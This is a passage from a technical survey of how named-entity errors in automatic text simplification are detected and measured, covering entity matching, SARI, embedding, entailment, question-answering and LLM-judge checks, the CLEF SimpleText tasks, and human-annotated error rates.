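Pronouns rarely affect recall if the comparison covers whole documents and counts distinct names, because the name usually appears elsewhere in the text. Recall falls when a description such as "the carmaker" is the only reference to General Motors in the rewrite.

Coreference resolution software groups the expressions in a text that refer to the same thing. Faille and colleagues use it to find pronouns that stand for an input entity, and then assign any remaining pronoun to the main subject of the data. This shortcut suits their short texts, most of which describe one subject, but it would be risky for news. If a simplifier wrote "She became head of General Motors" without naming Barra, the shortcut would count her as mentioned even though the reader couldn't tell who "she" was.

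Entity linking connects each name to an entry in a database. It can show that "NYC" and "New York City" are the same place and that George Bush and George Washington are different people. Faille and colleagues combine a linker with coreference resolution, an alias dictionary, fuzzy matching and a tool that puts dates into one format. On 25,173 human-written texts with hand-labelled mentions, the combination found 74% of the mentions, and 75% of what it found was correct. These figures rise to 82% and 83% if mentions with slightly wrong boundaries are counted as correct.

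They also run the linker in reverse, looking for entities in the output that the input lacks. This finds only hallucinations that have a database entry, so it misses an invented private person or a made-up company. It also raises false alarms. A manual check confirmed hallucinations in 17 of the 36 texts the linker flagged for one system based on T5.

Other languages make matching harder. In Finnish, "in Helsinki" is "Helsingissä", so an exact comparison fails even when the name is correct. A tool that reduces words to their dictionary forms helps if it can handle names. Translation adds different scripts and different conventions for spelling the same name. *REBEAL* (2026), a study of machine translation, tests simple rules for detecting named-entity errors against human labels in three language pairs. A rule that flagged source entities missing from the translation fired 3,952 times and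 was right 18% of the time. Its precision ranged from 6% to 20% across language pairs, so a rule tuned on one pair needs to be checked again on another.

### Inspecting a sample by hand

Nan and colleagues checked their own recogniser and matching rule on ten randomly chosen reference summaries from XSum and found no mistakes. They conclude that the method is already highly accurate, but the check is too small to support that. XSum references contain about two counted names each, so the sample had about 20. Even if the method handled 14% of names wrongly, a sample of that size would contain no mistakes about one time in twenty. People wrote the summaries, so the check also missed difficult cases such as names that a model has garbled or half-replaced. It did not cover dates or numbers.

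A more useful sample deliberately includes many names that the software could not match, as Akani and colleagues' sample did. The overall percentages from such a sample don't describe ordinary outputs, so a developer who wants an overall error rate must weight each group by its real frequency.

The sample should also include every system under comparison. Faille and colleagues checked omissions that their detector had flagged in the output of five systems. False alarms made up 13% of the flags for the system with the most flagged texts, and all of the flags for the system with the fewest. The detector had flagged 51 of the latter system's 1,779 texts because it repeatedly failed to recognise the same nine entities. When a system makes few real errors, most of the flags are the detector's mistakes. In their 2024 study of BART's output, the detector's precision was 0.52 and its recall 0.66.

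This makes entity counts more useful for identifying a poor system than for choosing between two good ones. It also suggests correcting the counts by checking the most frequently flagged names first, since one missing alias may explain dozens of flags.

### Four document simplifiers

*Evaluating Document Simplification* (Cripwell, Legrand and Gardent, 2024) applies entity precision, recall and F1 to whole simplified documents. It compares four systems trained on Newsela. Two are versions of LED, which rewrites a paragraph at a time. The other two, PGDyn and ConBART, rewrite a sentence at a time, and ConBART also receives a condensed representation of the surrounding sentences. Every system except one version of LED follows a plan that marks each source sentence to be split, deleted, copied or rephrased.

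Cripwell and colleagues extract the names with spaCy, a language-processing library, but don't state how they match names or which entity types they include. They also measure how much each system copied from the source using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on shared word sequences. The Newsela results follow.

| Text | Precision | Recall | F1 | Length in tokens | Overlap with source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
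| Editors' references | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 672 | 44.6 |
| ConBART with plan | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 672 | 47.5 |
| PGDyn with plan | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 667 | 47.6 |
| LED with plan | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 683 | 49.1 |
| LED without plan | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 713 | 51.5 |

The professional editors score lowest on all three entity measures. By their precision score, 41% of the names in their texts have no support in the source, which is more than added explanations are likely to account for. The cause is probably strict matching, perhaps together with dates and numbers that the editors rounded or rephrased. The absolute values are therefore nearly useless as estimates of error, and a precision of 0.60 does not mean that a system invented 40% of its names. Each system can still be compared with the editors, since the same software scored both.

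By that comparison, the systems seem slightly more faithful than the editors, but they also copied more. A program that returned its source unchanged would score 1 for precision, recall and F1 while simplifying nothing. The table shows a milder form of this effect, with recall rising with overlap. LED without a plan has the highest recall, the longest output and the most overlap, and it did worst on both of the study's measures of simplicity. A recall above the editors' level may therefore mean a system kept names its readers didn't need.

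Cripwell and colleagues then ran the systems on 1,000 Wikipedia articles, this time without reference simplifications. They also asked crowd workers whether the simplified versions of 250 paragraphs were consistent with the originals.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Length in tokens | Overlap with source | Judged consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConBART with plan | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 598 | 29.5 | 76.0% |
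| PGDyn with plan | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 615 | 31.4 | 73.2% |
| LED with plan | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 602 | 32.0 | 68.4% |
| LED without plan | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 514 | 27.4 | 63.2% |

Moving to Wikipedia mainly lowered the systems' recall. Cripwell and colleagues found that, at the same target reading level, recall fell by 0.11 to 0.15 in the three systems with a plan, while precision changed by at most 0.03. Measuring precision alone would have missed most of the difference.

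The human ratings are in exactly the reverse order of entity precision. LED without a plan has the highest precision and the lowest rating. In many cases that raters marked down, it had deleted the whole paragraph. A deleted paragraph contains no names, so it can't lower the document's precision. Deletion should lower recall, yet this system's recall is still higher than that of PGDyn and ConBART.

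The reversal is weaker evidence than it looks, because the study compared only four systems, the raters saw paragraphs while the software scored documents, and the raters judged all the content rather than just the names. The study's two other automatic measures of faithfulness also gave the LED systems higher precision, so the problem isn't limited to counting names. Still, choosing a system by entity precision would have meant picking the one that raters found least faithful.

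### Why longer outputs have higher hallucination rates

The hallucination rate counts an output as bad if it contains a single unmatched name, so every extra name is another chance to fail. If each name has a probability *p* of being unsupported, independently of the others, an output with *n* names has this chance of being flagged:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With *p* at 2%, the chance of at least one wrong name is 4% for a sentence with two names, 18% for a paragraph with ten and 45% for a document with thirty. Entity precision is 98% in all three cases. Matching mistakes accumulate in the same way. If the software fails to match 2% of correct names, it will flag nearly half of faithful documents with thirty names.

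Published figures fit this pattern. Akani and colleagues found that 0.5% of the entities in BART's CNN/DailyMail summaries were unmatched, which flagged 3.86% of the summaries. The formula gives that figure if a summary has about eight entities. Lamelas found that small language models had moderately higher hallucination rates than GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 when simplifying ASSET sentences, and partly blames the length of the small models' outputs, which were often much longer than the source. Some of the extra names may have been real inventions, but the rate alone doesn't show whether the small models were more prone to inventing names or just wrote more text in which to do so.

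Differences in counting can affect hallucination rates even more than output length does. Flores and Cohan report a rate of 68.1% for a version of BART on CNN/DailyMail, nearly eighteen times Akani and colleagues' figure. The two versions were trained differently, but Akani and colleagues also checked for variants of source names before counting a summary as bad. Rates from different papers are therefore comparable only if the entity types, matching rules and output lengths are similar. Within one study, a developer can correct for length by comparing outputs with similar numbers of names, or by reporting unmatched names per hundred names alongside the hallucination rate.

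## Checking what the text says about each name

As in the example of Anna Lee and Paul Ortiz, a simplification can take all its names from the source and still make a false statement about them. *Overview of the CLEF 2025 SimpleText Task 2* (Vendeville, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. In the source, Partners In Health and its sister organisation in Lima, Socios En Salud, treat most of Peru's patients with multidrug-resistant tuberculosis. The simplified sentence begins "Socios En Salud (SES) and its sister organization in Lima, Peru". Entity recall falls because Partners In Health is missing, but neither recall nor precision detects the false implication that Socios En Salud has a sister organisation in Lima, when it is that organisation.

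Finding such errors takes a second check that compares statements. Testing each statement in the output against the source finds unsupported claims, and testing each statement in the source against the output finds omissions. Many tools designed for summaries do only the first test, so a text that has lost half its names can still get a perfect score.

### Word overlap with a reference

SARI, the most popular score for simplification, compares the output with both the source and a human reference. It lists the words that the output added to the source, kept from it and deleted from it, then does the same for the reference. For each of the three operations, it computes an F1 score for how well the two lists agree, then averages the three scores. The original formula uses only precision for deletions. The full score repeats this for sequences of two, three and four words.

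Suppose the source is "Clara Whitcombe joined Norvane Shipping in Rotterdam as chief engineer" and the reference is "Clara Whitcombe now works for Norvane Shipping in Rotterdam." If we count only single words, three possible outputs score as follows.

| Output | Added | Kept | Deleted | SARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara Whitcombe now works for Norvane Shipping in Antwerp. | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
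| Clara Whitcombe now works for Norvane Shipping. | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Clara Whitcombe has a new job at Norvane Shipping in Rotterdam. | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

The only output with all the right names scores lowest, because its writer chose different words from the editor's. Replacing Rotterdam with Antwerp lowers the score only slightly, since it changes one word. Leaving out a name also lowers it only slightly, and if the editor had left out Rotterdam too, the omission would raise the SARI score. Reporting SARI's three parts separately doesn't solve this, because each part mixes names with ordinary wording.

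In the 2025 task, Vendeville and colleagues aligned sources with outputs and looked for surplus sentences at the end. One system had added such sentences to 81% of its 666 documents, yet its SARI was 42.9 out of 100. Another system, which worked sentence by sentence, had done so in only 17 of 9,160 cases and scored 40.9. The alignment is a rough proxy and the two systems worked on different units, but SARI clearly did not distinguish them by how much they invented.

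### Embedding similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings should have similar lists. The simplest version of this check computes one embedding for the source and one for the output, then measures the angle between them. BERTScore instead gives each token an embedding that depends on its context, finds the most similar token in the other text, and averages the similarity scores. The average over the output's tokens is a kind of precision, and the average over the source's tokens is a kind of recall.

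Swapped names are hard for this method to detect. Rotterdam and Antwerp are both large ports in the Low Countries, so their embeddings are likely to be close. If "Antwerp" matched "Rotterdam" at 0.9 and the other nine words in the sentence matched perfectly, the average would be 0.99. Replacing "joined" with "works for" could easily lower the score more. A missing name lowers recall because its tokens have no good match, but the effect is small in a text of hundreds of words.

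Small additions cause the same difficulty. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026), a study of machine translation, tested LaBSE, a model that embeds sentences from different languages. On a small hand-labelled set, LaBSE was inadequate for detecting slight, on-topic additions. An invented employer or birthplace is often this kind of addition.

A further problem is that most of these scores were designed for sentences, not long texts. *Adapting Sentence-Level Automatic Metrics for Document-Level Simplification Evaluation* (Maddela and Alva-Manchego, 2025) divides long texts into groups of related sentences from the source, output and reference, scores each group, and averages the results. On simplified Wikipedia paragraphs, this raised BERTScore's correlation with human ratings of preserved meaning from 0.04 to 0.42. Grouping also suits checks on names, since an error makes up a larger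 share of a short passage.

### Entailment

An entailment classifier takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis. It outputs the probabilities that the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. SummaC, a tool for checking summaries, applies such a classifier to long texts. Its simpler version has four steps:

1. Split the source and the output into sentences.
2. Compute the probability that each source sentence implies each output sentence.
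3. For each output sentence, keep the highest probability.
4. Average these over the output.

If the output wrongly places Whitcombe's job in Antwerp, no source sentence implies that claim, so the score should fall. But a classifier may still give a high probability that one sentence implies another when the two differ by one word. Averaging can also hide an error, since one false sentence in ten lowers the average by at most 0.1. A developer looking for wrong names should therefore record the lowest sentence score as well as the average.

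Several source sentences may also together support a sentence that none of them implies alone, as with Churchill's Nobel Prize. Using a passage or the whole source as the premise avoids this problem, if the classifier can take a text that long.

Dependency arc entailment (DAE) makes a finer comparison. A parser links each word in the output to the word it depends on. In "Paul Ortiz sued Anna Lee", it links "Ortiz" to "sued" as the subject and "Lee" to "sued" as the object. A classifier then estimates whether the source supports each link. If Lee sued Ortiz in the source, the classifier should reject both links, and the developer can see which part of the sentence is wrong. The same method can catch Antwerp through its link to the rest of the sentence.

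Neither tool penalises a missing name when it checks the output against the source. "Clara Whitcombe joined a company" follows from the source, so it passes even though the company's name is missing. To find omissions, the developer has to make the output the premise and test statements from the source as hypotheses. Whole source sentences work badly as hypotheses because any acceptable cut makes them fail. It works better to break the source into short statements, such as "Whitcombe works for Norvane Shipping", and test only those that the intended readers need.

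### Question answering

QAFactEval, another tool for summaries, selects names and other noun phrases in the output and generates a question that each one answers. A second model answers the questions using the source, and a third compares those answers with the selected phrases. For the output about Antwerp, the question might be "Where does Clara Whitcombe work?" The answer is Antwerp in the output and Rotterdam in the source, so the check finds the substitution and supplies the right name. If the output contains an invented entity, the source usually contains no answer to the question.

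This check also works when a correct name appears in a false statement. The question "Who did Paul Ortiz sue?" has no answer in a source that reports only that Lee sued him. But an answering model may still pick the nearest name, Lee, and the check will then miss the error.

Questions generated from the simplified text don't cover names that it omits. To find these omissions, the software can generate questions from the source and look for the answers in the simplified text. For example, "Which company did Whitcombe join?" has no answer in "An engineer has a new job in Rotterdam", which shows that the simplified text omits Norvane Shipping. The developer can again restrict the questions to facts that readers need. Several models process each question, so a poor question or a model's failure to answer it can look like an error in the text.

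### LLM judges

An LLM judge receives the source, the output and evaluation instructions. Maddela and Alva-Manchego use Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, to score how well a simplification preserves meaning. The model first turns a description of the task into rating instructions, then uses them to rate the simplification from 1 to 5. The final score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the model's probability for each. If the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to 4 and 0.3 to 5, the final score is 4.3.

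A judge model can in principle find every kind of error with names, including a correct name in a false statement. But a single score for meaning doesn't show which error it found, or whether it checked for omissions. It is more useful to give the model two separate tasks. In the first, it lists each claim in the output that involves a name and quotes the source passage that supports it. In the second, it lists the names in the source and marks those that the output neither mentions nor clearly refers to. A person or a simple program can then check that the quoted passages appear in the source.

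### How well the scores match human labels

Devaraj and colleagues compared several of these measures with crowd workers' labels for the severity of insertions, deletions and substitutions in simplified sentences. These labels also cover information other than names.

The table gives rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. SARI and the similarity measures should fall as errors get worse, so useful ones have negative correlations. FactCC and DAE estimate inconsistency, so their correlations should be positive. FactCC is a classifier trained on artificial errors. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words across both.

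| Measure | Insertion | Deletion | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARI, range over eight sets of outputs | −0.144 to 0.105 | −0.275 to 0.267 | −0.183 to 0.262 |
| Jaccard similarity | −0.385 | −0.695 | −0.101 |
| Sentence-BERT similarity | −0.375 | −0.724 | −0.182 |
| BERTScore | −0.400 | −0.748 | −0.125 |
| FactCC | 0.311 | 0.418 | 0.165 |
| DAE | 0.109 | 0.217 | 0.277 |

SARI correlates only weakly with errors, and the sign of the correlation changes with the system and dataset. In 14 of the 24 correlations, higher scores accompany worse errors. BERTScore tracks deletion well, but the much cruder Jaccard similarity does almost as well, so BERTScore is probably mostly measuring how many words were removed. Low similarity is a reasonable warning of heavy cutting, but it doesn't show whether the cut words included an important name.

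DAE is the best measure for substitution, though its correlation of 0.277 is still weak. The human labels may partly explain this. Most sentences had no substitution, and on the reference simplifications the annotators' agreement about substitutions was only 0.20 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.64 for deletions. Labels this uncertain limit how strongly any measure can correlate with them. Devaraj and colleagues also say they average the lowest probabilities that a link lacks support, which would select the best-supported links in each sentence. They probably meant the most doubtful links, but if the wording is accurate, the result understates what DAE can do.

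They also trained their own detector, using 1,004 further labelled examples and 10,000 artificial ones. To make artificial insertions, they replaced names with pronouns or removed phrases, then swapped source and output so that the missing material looked like an addition. On a 100-point F1 scale, the detector scored 52 for the most serious deletions, 30 for insertions and 9.5 for substitutions. Its training data included only 33 human-labelled examples of serious substitution.

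Later tests include language-model judges. Maddela and Alva-Manchego took 60 news simplifications by ChatGPT and made several damaged versions of each, by removing the longest fifth of the sentences, adding two sentences from the same article, or adding two from a different article. They counted how often each measure scored the damaged version below the original.

| Measure | Sentences removed | Added from same article | Added from another article |
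|---|---|---|---|
| SARI | 88% | 45% | 63% |
| BERTScore | 83% | 97% | 100% |
| QuestEval (question answering) | 63% | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 3 judge | 83% | 97% | 98% |

The judge did well, but so did BERTScore, which is weak on substitutions. Whole added sentences are much easier to detect than one wrong city. QuestEval's 20% is surprising because it had the highest correlation (0.56) of any measure in the study with human ratings of meaning on Wikipedia paragraphs. The added sentences may have answered some of the questions QuestEval drew from the source, which would raise the score.

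How people treat omissions also affects which measure looks best. On the Wikipedia paragraphs, where raters penalised deletions heavily, the judge's correlation was 0.42 and BERTScore's was 0.04. In another dataset, where people answered comprehension questions using only the simplified news text, BERTScore reached 0.37 and the judge 0.31. A developer should therefore choose a measure using ratings that follow the same rule about acceptable cuts as the intended product.

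*DETECT* (Korobeynikova, Battisti and colleagues, 2026) used three language models with seven or eight billion parameters each as judges of simplified German news sentences, and averaged their scores. Three native speakers rated the same 360 simplifications. The judges' scores for preserved meaning correlated with the human ratings at 0.77, compared with 0.48 for BERTScore and 0.04 for SARI.

The judges were much less reliable on some outputs than that average suggests. In one cluster, people gave overall scores below 20 out of 100 while the judges gave between 40 and 100. The judges did not consistently penalise hallucinated content, although they were instructed to, and they sometimes gave different scores to the same text. They also failed to judge simplicity and meaning separately. Their scores for the two correlated at 0.82, compared with 0.25 for the human raters, so an easy sentence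 with a wrong name could score too high for meaning.

Korobeynikova and colleagues' judges are small by current standards, and they expect larger models to follow the instructions more reliably, so these faults may not appear in stronger models. Flores and Cohan's earlier report that GPT-4 missed unsupported dates is also mostly of historical interest, because newer models have replaced GPT-4.

Neither of these studies changed one name at a time, so they don't establish how well judges detect swapped or missing names. A developer can test this by taking outputs that people have confirmed as faithful and making three damaged copies of each. The first copy replaces a name with another of the same type, the second removes a name that readers need, and the third exchanges two names so that each takes the other's role. The developer can then count how often the judge flags each type of copy and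 how often it wrongly flags the originals.

### The CLEF detection tasks

The SimpleText track at CLEF, the Conference and Labs of the Evaluation Forum, runs shared tasks on simplifying scientific texts, in which research teams test their systems on the same data. In one 2025 task, teams had to identify "spurious" sentences in simplifications from earlier years, first without the source text and then with it.

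The organisers labelled a sentence spurious if more than 10% of its tokens did not align with the source. This rule measures new wording rather than error. "Clara Whitcombe joined Norvane Shipping in Antwerp as chief engineer" names the wrong city, but it would count as grounded because only one of its ten words is new, which is exactly 10%. "Clara Whitcombe now works for Norvane Shipping in Rotterdam as its chief engineer" is faithful, but it would count as spurious because four of its thirteen words are new.

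The rule marked about 90% of the test sentences as spurious. A program that marked every sentence as spurious would have a precision of about 0.90, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.95. Papers should report this baseline and AUROC alongside a detector's scores. AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen spurious sentence higher than a randomly chosen grounded one, so guessing gives 0.5.

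| Detector | Source available | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "spurious" | Not needed | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Run named "all-true" | No | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Trained BERT classifier | No | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Trained cross-encoder | Yes | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.81 | 0.69 |

Without the source, the best F1 only equaled the baseline, and no listed run had an AUROC above 0.70. Vendeville and colleagues call the high scores without sources unexpected but acknowledge that label imbalance may partly explain them. Some sentences were easy to identify from the output alone because they contained leftover chatbot text, such as an announcement that a simplified sentence would follow, but a plausible invented name has no such marker.

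The best detectors clearly beat the baseline when they had the source. One was the cross-encoder, which processes the source and output together. But the organisers computed the labels by aligning the source with the output, so a program with both texts could in principle repeat the alignment. A near-perfect score therefore shows that a model has learned the labelling rule, but is weak evidence that it can find false statements.

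This also makes the weak results of general-purpose methods hard to interpret, because GPT-4o may have accepted accurate paraphrases that the rule marked as spurious. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Scientific Text Simplification using Ensemble Approaches* (Marturi and Elwazzan, 2025) combined a trained classifier with similarity, entailment and an LLM, but reached an AUROC of only 0.68 even with the source.

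A second 2025 task used human labels and is more informative. Teams had to assign error types to 2,659 sentences, using 14 types in four groups. The best F1 was 0.76 for recognising a sentence without errors, 0.30 for the group that includes contradictions of the source and of the world, and 0.37 for the group that includes lost content and out-of-scope additions. The training data may have contributed to the two low scores, because its errors were artificial while those in the test were real. The types also overlap. GPT-4o labelled the sentence about Socios En Salud as both a faithfulness hallucination and a loss of informative content, which is reasonable because the sentence has both faults.

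By 2026 the task had a different set of labels. *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* lists five types of error: leaked instructions, ungrounded injection, generation failure, repetitive content and grounded overgeneration. An invented name would presumably count as ungrounded injection. None of the types covers a missing name, so a system could do well on the task without detecting any lost names.

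The main 2026 score is macro F1, the average of the F1 for sentences or documents with errors and the F1 for those without. A program that always gives the same answer can't score above 0.5, so this avoids the previous year's main problem. On whole documents, AIIR Lab came first with 0.820 and Writerslogic second with 0.809. When the teams had to name the type of error, their accuracy was 83% and 80%, respectively. Because most sentences had no error, these accuracy figures again need to be compared with a baseline.

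Writerslogic took a classifier already trained on entailment and trained it further on 350,000 labelled pairs. The classifier compares each output sentence with only the most relevant source sentence, so it can fail when the support is spread over several sentences. It scored 0.92 on the development data but 0.81 on the test data. An older method based on word overlap, sentence position and similar features fell further, from 0.87 to 0.70. Developers should therefore expect a detector to do worse on new texts than on those they used to tune it. Errors tended to cluster towards the end of a document, so reviewers with little time can start there.

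### Which check to use

Counting names should come first because it takes little computation. Comparing statements can then settle doubtful cases and find errors that counting misses. The choices below are based mostly on how the methods work, since published tests rarely assess names separately.

| Error | First check | Second check |
|---|---|---|
| Entity hallucination | Find output names with no match in the source | Test the claim against the source with entailment or an LLM judge |
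| Entity disappearance | Find source names with no match in the output | Draw questions from the source about names that readers need, and answer them from the output |
| Entity substitution | Look for an unmatched name in each text with the same role | Draw a question from the output and compare the source's answer |
| Entity distortion | Compare the spelling with the closest source name | Have a person confirm it |
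| Correct name in a false statement | Counting can't find this | Use DAE, question answering or an LLM judge, from output to source |

SARI is unsuitable for all five. Similarity scores can help find outputs with heavy cuts for closer inspection, but a high score is not evidence that the names are right.

Vendeville and colleagues propose that software filter out the error-free sentences and people examine samples of the rest. The best filter in their task had an F1 of 0.76 and still made many mistakes, so reviewers should also examine a random sample of the sentences the software marks as error-free, especially in medical or legal texts, where one wrong name can do harm.

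## How often systems lose or invent names

Studies have used human reviewers to measure how often simplification systems lose or add information, but most count information of every kind, not just names. Their figures therefore give a rough upper limit on how often sentences lose an important name, and don't show how far below that limit the true rate is.

### Five systems in 2022

Devaraj and colleagues published the most detailed figures from before the spread of chatbots, though they counted information in general, not just names. Their sample had 759 pairs of source and reference sentences from WikiLarge and 800 from Newsela, always using Newsela's simplest version. Three workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, graded each pair after passing a test on ten examples.

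The workers graded insertion, deletion and substitution separately. A grade of 0 meant no change or a trivial one, 1 meant a larger change that kept the main idea, and 2 meant a change that lost the main idea. A separate label marked unintelligible text. The team used the majority grade, and if all three workers disagreed, it discarded the pair for that type of change.

The team then had the outputs of five systems graded in the same way. Dress and EditNTS are recurrent networks, while Access, ControlTS and T5 are based on Transformers. The table gives the percentage of sentences with grade 1, then with grade 2. The reference figures come from the test sets.

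| Text | Data | Insertion | Deletion | Substitution | Unintelligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | WikiLarge | 6.3 / 0.3 | 18.0 / 3.5 | 6.7 / 0.9 | 2 |
| Dress | WikiLarge | 0.8 / 0.8 | 24.6 / 26.2 | 4.1 / 4.9 | 7 |
| EditNTS | WikiLarge | 4.9 / 0.8 | 24.2 / 20.8 | 4.1 / 7.4 | 0 |
| Access | WikiLarge | 8.2 / 0.9 | 34.9 / 5.7 | 18.6 / 8.2 | 2 |
| ControlTS | WikiLarge | 7.8 / 1.7 | 39.1 / 11.3 | 15.1 / 1.7 | 2 |
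| T5 | WikiLarge | 1.6 / 0.8 | 14.4 / 3.2 | 1.6 / 0.0 | <1 |
| Human references | Newsela | 20.2 / 11.1 | 40.8 / 42.9 | 3.8 / 0.8 | <1 |
| Dress | Newsela | 0.0 / 0.0 | 29.2 / 32.1 | 6.5 / 15.9 | 10 |
| EditNTS | Newsela | 0.7 / 2.7 | 19.0 / 44.2 | 2.1 / 6.2 | 27 |
| T5 | Newsela | 9.6 / 7.0 | 43.7 / 26.9 | 5.9 / 0.0 | 2 |

Every system deleted information far more often than it inserted any. Judging from the percentages, only about 110 to 150 outputs were graded per system and dataset, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. The gap on WikiLarge between T5 (3.2% serious deletions) and Dress (26.2%) is too large to be explained by chance.

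T5 did well on WikiLarge partly because it changed so little. Nearly all outputs had no insertion, and among these the average edit distance from the source (0 means an exact copy) was 0.08 for T5 and between 0.18 and 0.24 for the other four systems. On Newsela, T5 rewrote about as heavily as Dress, and its rate of serious deletion was only a little lower.

Newsela's professional editors made serious deletions at a higher rate than either Dress or T5. One source sentence quotes Josh Updike, creative director of Rethink Leisure & Entertainment, on the cost of making sausage. The reference simplification is "The company is working on several projects in China and Asia." It omits both Updike and his company, although the company's name may have moved to a neighbouring sentence. Devaraj and colleagues also use "error" for every graded change, including changes that some systems would make on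 purpose. The 42.9% is therefore not an estimate of how often editors made mistakes.

A deletion that loses a name can be graded minor or serious. Replacing a name with a pronoun is minor, as is cutting two song titles from a sentence about the musician Mayfield. The system Dress received the serious grade when it shortened a sentence about a scene in J. K. Rowling's fiction and removed both the character Cedric and the point that retrieving his body showed selflessness. Many graded deletions involve no name, so these percentages can't be converted into a rate for lost names.

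At least two of the three workers agreed on a grade for 95% to 96% of pairs, but this overstates how reliable the grades are, because most grades for insertion and substitution were 0. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.64 for deletion, 0.43 for insertion and 0.20 for substitution. The deletion figures are therefore the most reliable of the three, and the substitution figures are weak evidence.

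Serious deletions tended to occur in sentences that had become much shorter. On average, Newsela references with no deletion were 1.5% longer than their sources, those with a minor deletion were 35% shorter, and those with a serious deletion were 50% shorter. For WikiLarge references, the corresponding changes were +3%, −22% and −36%. Four of the five systems followed the same pattern. Access was the exception, but only about six of its outputs had a serious deletion. A developer can therefore use a large drop in length to choose outputs for review, as long as the sample also includes some that stayed the same length.

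Results were worse on medical text, though the sample was very small. One trained annotator compared ten paragraphs simplified by a version of BART with the Cochrane abstracts they came from. All ten had lost something, and three had at least one serious error of some type. In one, "1300 amyotrophic lateral sclerosis patients" became "1300 patients", so the name of the disease was missing from the sentence that introduced the trials.

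### Questions that readers couldn't answer

Agrawal and Carpuat (2023), in *Do Text Simplification Systems Preserve Meaning?*, tested paragraphs, which reduces the problem of information moving between sentences. They took 60 paragraphs from *Guardian* articles, with three multiple-choice questions on each, and recruited 112 native English speakers. Each participant read six texts, all of the same type: originals, human simplifications, or the output of one of nine systems. Every question had one right answer, three wrong ones, and an option for readers who thought the text didn't support any answer.

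This design measures lost information in general, but a lost name can affect the result. For example, one paragraph quotes the roboticist Daniel Huber, and one question is about what his program will enable drones to do. If a simplifier removed his name, a reader might not know whose program the text describes. The test wouldn't detect the loss of a name that none of the questions depended on.

Agrawal and Carpuat publish the percentages for the right and wrong answers, and the remainder is the share judged unanswerable.

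| Text | Judged unanswerable | Answered correctly | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.2% | 78.3% | 137 |
| Human simplification | 14.4% | 77.2% | 118 |
| MUSS, supervised | 13.9% | 76.1% | 127 |
| ControlT5-Wiki | 15.0% | 74.4% | 135 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 15.0% | 74.4% | 123 |
| MUSS, unsupervised | 16.1% | 73.3% | 125 |
| EditCL, grade 7 | 17.2% | 69.4% | 135 |
| ControlSup, grade 5 | 17.2% | 67.8% | 124 |
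| EditCL, grade 5 | 18.3% | 69.4% | 131 |
| ControlSup, grade 7 | 20.0% | 70.6% | 133 |
| Keep It Simple | 64.4% | 20.5% | 74 |

The grades are the US school levels that two of the systems aimed for. Both versions of MUSS are built on BART, and Keep It Simple is an unsupervised system based on GPT-2.

Agrawal and Carpuat emphasise that readers judged at least 14% of questions unanswerable from even the best system's output (25 of 180). But readers also judged 12% unanswerable from the original (22) and 14% from the human simplification (26), often because a question required a complicated inference. By this measure, the best systems lost little that the questions tested. Only Keep It Simple, which also cut the paragraphs almost in half, was clearly much worse than the human texts.

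To remove the effect of hard questions, Agrawal and Carpuat looked only at those that readers had found answerable from both human-written texts. The best system kept 92% of these answerable. The other 8% may include real losses but probably overstates them, because only one person answered each question for each version, apart from a small repeat sample in which agreement was moderate. A new reader given the original might also have called some of these questions unanswerable.

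Readers didn't always choose "unanswerable" when information was lost. With ChatGPT's texts, 9.4% of answers were the option that reflects a plausible misreading of the right passage, compared with 6.1% with the originals. The difference is only six questions, but it fits the concern that readers of a simplified text may not notice errors or omissions.

### Language models at CLEF

Vendeville and colleagues used their error categories to label 2,659 simplified sentences from scientific abstracts. The sentences came from systems based on large language models that were entered in the 2024 SimpleText track. Ten annotators, who could mark several errors in a sentence, found at least one in 69% of the sentences.

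That figure needs careful interpretation because it includes punctuation mistakes, repetition and stray formatting. The error types below are the most relevant to names, though none is limited to names.

| Error | Sentences | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of important content | 520 | 19.6% |
| Out-of-scope generation | 418 | 15.7% |
| Contradiction of the source | 360 | 13.5% |
| Overgeneralisation | 306 | 11.5% |
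| Overspecification | 136 | 5.1% |
| Contradiction of general knowledge | 23 | 0.9% |

Vendeville and colleagues divide content errors into information errors, which affected 19% of sentences, and simplification errors, which affected 44%. Some sentences had both, so between 44% and 63% had at least one.

Five annotators labelled the same 104 sentences, but their agreement was poor. Vendeville and colleagues measured it with Fleiss' kappa, on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.26 for simplification errors, which include lost content, and 0.02 for information errors, which include contradictions of the source. Other annotators could therefore have produced a figure quite different from 13.5%. Eight of the sentences appeared twice, and only two of the five annotators labelled them the same way both times.

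In their overview of the 2025 task, Vendeville and colleagues report that 17 of 36 runs (sets of outputs that teams submitted) from 2024 had whole sentences with no basis in the source for at least 10% of the inputs. Fourteen of these runs had such sentences for at least 20% of the inputs, and seven for at least half. In one case, the source abstract proposes a way to enlarge digital images, and the simplification adds that the methods "are designed to help people with mental health problems".

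These counts describe submitted systems, not the share of all sentences that were invented. Just over half of the runs stayed below 10%, while a few did extremely badly. Some of the surplus text was leftover prompt or chatbot commentary, which a program could have removed. An invented sentence may contain no names, and a system that adds no sentences can still put the wrong city in an otherwise correct sentence.

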